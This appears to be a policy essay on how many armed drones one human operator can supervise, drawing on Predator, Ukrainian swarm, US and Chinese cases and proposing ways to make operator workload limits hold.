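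Defenders face large attacks too. On 6 November 2026, a headline below UNN's *Group control of drones has allowed the delivery of supplies* reported a Russian attack with 227 drones. Stopping that many with one pilot per interceptor takes many pilots in the right places at once. RBC-Ukraine's *One operator, multiple drones* (2026) describes plans for a single operator to control swarms of interceptors.

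### One pilot for four Predators

The US Air Force began testing a control station for four Predators in September 2005, and a crew used it over Iraq six months later. Dumboski (2006), in *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*, explains that one pilot could attack a target with one Predator while the other three flew near stationary targets.

Each Predator kept its own sensor operator. If the normal crew was one pilot and one sensor operator, four Predators now needed five people instead of eight. The pilot still decided how to carry out each attack, but could attend closely to only one attack at a time.

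Commanders were short of pilots and ground stations, and they liked the system because it allowed more flights from each. By July 2006, the pilots in training were already flying combat missions. They had worked up to controlling three aircraft at once and expected to reach four by the following January. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force had only one such console, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada.

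As of May 2009, the Air Force was flying each Predator with one crew from one station, and its chief of staff, Gen. Norton Schwartz, was telling defense leaders he wanted pilots to fly more than one at a time, according to SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants* (2009).

The briefing two months later contained a plan for this. From 2012, each multi-aircraft station would handle two patrols. Later, at a date still marked "TBD", software would fly half of the 50 patrols, and the total number of pilots would fall from 570 to 150.

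Having one person fly two patrols would account for only 125 of the 420 pilots saved. Another 70 would no longer be needed to fly aircraft to and from the patrol areas. The remaining 225 would be saved by automating some patrols, which would need 25 pilots to monitor them instead of 250 to fly them. If those 25 worked the same shifts as everyone else, each pilot on duty would monitor about ten armed aircraft.

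The Air Force illustrated the idea with a container port, where automation had replaced four operators per crane with one operator for six cranes. But an automated crane can usually stop and wait until its operator is free, while a Reaper has to stay in the air and may lose its target.

The Air Force doesn't seem to have clearly explained in public why the effort stalled. One likely reason is that the four-Predator station suited quiet missions. If two Predators found targets at once, the pilot had to neglect one or hand it over, and keeping a spare pilot for such moments would offset part of the staff savings. The need for sensor operators also limited those savings.

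Training was probably another problem, because the Air Force was struggling to prepare pilots for one drone and was in a poor position to give them four. In a report by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Lt. Col. Robert Herz, who studied Predator accidents for his doctorate, said the Air Force had sent pilots to war with "the bare minimum training required." He attributed 71% of the accidents between 2003 and 2006 to human error.

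In the mid-2010s, DARPA's CODE program (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) was meant to let drones work as a group when jamming cut most of their communications. One mission supervisor would set the task, and the drones would find and engage targets under established rules of engagement. CODE's designers expected the supervisor to leave much more to the software than the Predator pilot, who had controlled each attack. Flight tests in the Arizona desert in 2018 and 2019 combined real and simulated aircraft, and DARPA then passed the software to the Navy.

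### What the person in charge still decides

The best-documented swarm in combat uses software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Cherevko (2025) reports in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* that one unit had used it more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had launched up to eight together, and tests had used up to 25. The operator chose an area to search and gave the order to attack once the drones had found a target. The drones then planned their routes and timed their bomb drops.

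The software cut the crew from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. With three drones, that is still one person per drone. The operator can fairly be said to command the whole swarm, but counting only operators would leave out the planner and the navigator.

Another Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, assigns up to five heavy bombers to one pilot, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. The bombers fly themselves to targets that can be more than 25 minutes away, and the pilot connects to each one for only a few minutes to aim its strike. If the pilot needs five minutes per bomber and each flies by itself for 50, the fan-out formula gives a ceiling of eleven bombers. A pilot with five therefore has plenty of spare time, provided the bombers reach their targets one after another.

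It is hard to tell how common swarms are in the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's Arms Monitor notes that some writers describe Swarmer's technology as still in testing, while others say it is in regular use. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* reports that swarms are not used at a "meaningful scale" on Ukraine's battlefields. Kryzhanivska's *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (2026) reports a claim by Swarmer's global chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, that one of its swarms can include up to 690 drones. According to razomua.media's *Swarmer heads to Nasdaq*, the company claims data from more than 100,000 combat missions, but its 2025 revenue was only $310,000. Such low revenue hardly suggests that armies are buying swarms of hundreds of drones, though Swarmer may have given some software away to gain experience.

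The Pentagon is holding a competition called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator for software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of air, land and sea vehicles. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* puts the prizes at up to $100 million. A commander would describe the desired effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language, and the software would turn them into instructions for the vehicles.

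The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program involves smaller groups of drones, which will accompany crewed fighters. Early planning assumed two drones for each fighter. But the person directing them may also have to fly a fighter, so even two could be a substantial burden.

The Pentagon also plans to put swarm software on LUCAS, an attack drone costing about $35,000 that American forces launched in large numbers in the war against Iran. The project is to end in a demonstration in which one operator controls a lead drone and the others follow it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Φονικά σμήνη ιπτάμενων ρομπότ*.

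The manufacturer Swarm Aero says one operator could manage 35 of its Gamera aircraft, which have 22-meter wings and can carry large missiles. Chip.pl's *Jeden operator i 35 latających kolosów* (2026) reports that the company's software coordinated several kinds of vehicle under one operator during a US Navy exercise, but the exercise did not test 35 Gameras.

The highest recent claim comes from China. In January 2026, according to NDTV, state television showed a National University of Defence Technology test in which it said one soldier controlled more than 200 drones. The state company CETC claims one person can control a swarm of 96. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* reports that each launch vehicle carries 48 drones, so a full swarm needs two launchers, plus a command vehicle and a support vehicle. The 1:96 ratio doesn't count the people who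 drive, load and repair these vehicles.

| System | Evidence | Drones per person giving orders | What that person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator station | Combat use in 2006 | Four in tests; up to three in early training over Iraq | How to carry out each attack, one at a time |
| Swarmer | Combat use | Usually three, up to eight | Where to search, and whether to attack the target found |
| Lasar's Group | Combat use | Up to five | How to line up each strike |
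| Ukrainian cargo drones | Front-line use | A group of unstated size | Where to fly; takes manual control in the final minutes |
| CODE | Flight tests with simulated aircraft | One group | The mission; the drones were to engage targets under set rules |
| AVO | Competition under way | A mixed fleet | Desired effects, limits, timing and priorities |
| LUCAS with swarm software | Demonstration planned | One swarm | How to direct the lead drone |
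| Gamera | Manufacturer's claim | 35 | The goals of the mission |
| CETC swarm | Company's claim | 96 | Unclear |
| Chinese university test | State television's claim | More than 200 | Unclear |

Every figure above eight drones in the table is a claim. Even if the claims are true, being able to control 200 drones in flight does not mean being able to judge their targets. If each drone proposed a target every ten minutes, as in the earlier illustration, the soldier would have three seconds to judge each target. CETC's engineers say their drones can "operate entirely on their own without human controls," according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). That would explain how one person can be in charge of 96 drones, but it would also mean that the person may control very little of what the drones do.

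### How a limit could weaken

In its 2009 plan, the US Air Force counted 225 pilots as saved by untested software that had no delivery date. The plan did limited harm because the Air Force went on using large crews. But if a force trains only 150 pilots and the software doesn't work as planned, it can't quickly find the other 420 it needs. Commanders would then have to ground drones or give each pilot too many.

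Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words in the war, because people apply it to any large attack by Shaheds. Kupriienko uses a narrower definition, in which every drone knows about all the others and can make decisions without a leader. If a law counted a swarm as one vehicle, armed forces would have a reason to prefer the broad definition. No force is known to have used the word to get around a staffing limit, so this is conjecture.

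**Shortening each approval.** In the nine-drone illustration, the operator took 45 seconds to judge a target. If a commander told operators to take 15 seconds, the same 70% cap would allow 28 drones. The operator's logged busy time would not rise, so the force would still comply with the cap. Whether this would happen with drone swarms is also conjecture. Public accounts of Ukraine's swarms describe who orders an attack but give little detail on how long that person looks at the target.

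The evidence on moving from consent to exception is more worrying. In 2025, Swarmer said that humans approved its strikes, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. In 2026, Kupriienko described a different arrangement to a Ukrainian business outlet, in which a person sends ten drones into an area to find and strike tanks or jamming equipment and is responsible for making sure no civilians are there. He compared this to a "kill box," a term from NATO doctrine, and to rocket artillery.

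Both accounts may be true of different missions. But approving an area is much less demanding than approving each target, and a civilian vehicle can enter the area after the operator approves it. Kupriienko also said that an operator can step in when one drone goes wrong, but that intervention in a swarm "becomes impossible." If he is right, the arrangement isn't even management by exception, because the operator has no usable veto. It is unclear how often Ukrainian units work this way.

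A cap on decisions would not limit the number of drones per release if it counted each release as one decision. At ten drones per release, nine releases in ten minutes would send out ninety drones but count as nine decisions.

Under the 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior-level review of a new autonomous weapon, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. This waiver doesn't cover how many drones an operator supervises, but it is a likely model for one that would. In civil aviation, waivers let companies show that a higher ratio is safe. Military waivers based on urgency could instead allow a higher ratio without evidence that it is safe, since a commander would ask for one when there was no time to test.

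The current US leadership might readily grant such requests. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, he said that the "pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He could have meant slow purchasing more than safety rules. UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group* reports that the command still needs approval from Congress.

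**Suspending the limit in wartime.** No country has had a workload limit to suspend, so the closest evidence comes from training. Herz blamed wartime demand for the minimal preparation Predator pilots received before they were sent out. Pilots learning to control several Predators also flew combat missions before they had finished training. These cases suggest that when commanders badly need more drones in the air, they accept operators who are less ready than they would like, though neither case shows that the Air Force broke its own rules.

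### Why commanders might want to keep the limit

Commanders have their own reasons not to overload operators. An operator who misses a friendly unit may kill soldiers from the same army, and one who approves a wrecked tank as a target wastes a munition needed at the front. Operators can also lose the drone. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a Predator crashed in the Afghan mountains because two operators focused too narrowly while one handed control to the other. The loss, including a Hellfire missile, came to about $3.8 million. Since this happened even with two operators on one aircraft, commanders have good reason to hesitate before assigning four to a single operator.

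The Air Force's history supports this argument. It was short of pilots and had a working four-Predator station and a chief of staff who wanted more automation, yet it still used large crews more than a decade later. Perhaps its commanders saw that the missions needed those people. In 2023, US Army Maj. Gen. Michael McCurry called it a paradox that the Army's unmanned formations were larger than its manned ones, according to The Droning Company's *Army* (2023). These forces may have kept large crews because they had no choice, but the result still counts against the idea that demand for fewer people always leads to smaller crews.

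More automation doesn't always save people or money either. Yevhen Lesin, of a Ukrainian drone brigade, warned that launching drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and takes more people, Euromaidan Press reports. According to a 2026 opinion article in The Washington Times, autonomy can make a drone so expensive that commanders hesitate to risk it, and a skilled pilot with a simple drone will outperform a poorly trained operator with a smart one.

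Whether automated drones would save money depends on how many simpler drones each one replaces. The Ukrainian developer Sine Engineering says a drone that can find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a night-capable drone with a pilot and automatic target lock. The company also says one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions. Ten would cost about $7,000, so the automated drone would be much cheaper. If it replaced only three, it would save little or nothing on equipment, although the force might still need fewer pilots.

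Better automation can also raise an operator's capacity without weakening human judgement. The pilots in Lasar's Group no longer have to spend 25 minutes flying each bomber to its target. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says one battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of adopting group control. The battalion may have changed other things too, but the claim is plausible, and delivering cargo doesn't require anyone to judge a target. A limit that stopped either unit from using the time it saved would make the war harder for that unit without protecting anyone.

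This strongly supports a limit based on what operators can do with a particular system, but it gives less reason to trust commanders to set that limit themselves. Their interest in saving drones shrinks as drones get cheaper. For the cost of that one Predator, a force could buy about 108 LUCAS drones or 5,400 of the $700 ones. Commanders may accept losing a few drones because an operator was busy if that lets them launch more.

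The harm from mistakes also falls on different people. A commander quickly notices a lost drone or a strike on friendly troops, but may never learn that a distant strike killed civilians. Self-interest therefore gives the least protection to civilians, whom international humanitarian law is supposed to protect from mistaken attacks.

### What would make a staffing limit hold

A force can comply with a limit only if it has enough trained operators. In the earlier illustration, a hundred busy drones required twelve operators on duty. If it takes ten people to keep one seat filled day and night, as it did for the Air Force's patrols, the force needs 120. A force that has trained only 60 will either leave half its drones on the ground or break the limit in the first week of a war. The force would have to test the system before deciding how many operators to train, because it may be too late to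 change the number once the drones arrive.

Outside auditors can check whether a military has enough operators to comply with a limit. GAO found that the Air Force was not tracking its progress toward having enough drone crews by 2024 to give them breaks from combat, and recommended that it start tracking this. Audits make a shortage harder to hide until a crisis, though they can't make a government hire anyone.

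Someone who gains nothing from a high ratio of drones to operators should run the tests. The AVO competition is a useful start, because its evaluators run live tests and consider whether each product reduces operator workload. The Pentagon has said it will publish the results once the competition ends. But it also wants one operator to direct a whole fleet, and it designed the competition to find products that make this possible. A separate body should be able to run the same tests with ordinary operators and conclude that each should supervise only a few drones, such as four.

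US policy provides some basis for stricter testing. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, cite national security guidance from June 2026 that requires AI systems in use to be reliable and controllable under rigorous testing. Their company's system coordinates teams of 200 aircraft, but only in simulation. Applying the guidance seriously would mean testing what happens when some of those aircraft fail in the field and a person has to step in.

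Logs would help detect two of the less obvious ways a limit can erode. If they record how long the operator viewed each target and what each approval covered, investigators can see the average viewing time fall from 45 seconds to 15, or see when operators began approving areas instead of individual targets. Someone outside the unit has to read the logs regularly, because nobody will notice a gradual change from a single mission.

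Engineers can build the limit into the control station as well. Once an operator has judged nine targets in ten minutes, for example, the station could send the next proposal to a colleague or let it expire. This would protect operators who are reluctant to refuse an order to take on more. It would also enforce the limit when nobody has time to check the rules.

The force owns the software that enforces the limit and can change it. Requiring a code from a senior officer outside the unit would make an override slower and leave a record of who authorized it. That would be enough to prevent casual violations, but a government that has decided to drop the limit can order a new version of the software.

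An outright ban on exceptions would probably fail for the same reason. A country under heavy attack would probably launch its interceptors even if it had run out of rested operators, and it may have good reason to when drones are incoming. The rule could allow a higher emergency limit for defense against incoming weapons, which would expire soon unless a named person renewed it. Drones without an available operator should not attack people, vehicles or buildings. Some commanders would break that rule in a desperate battle, but they would have to order it, and the log would record who gave the order.
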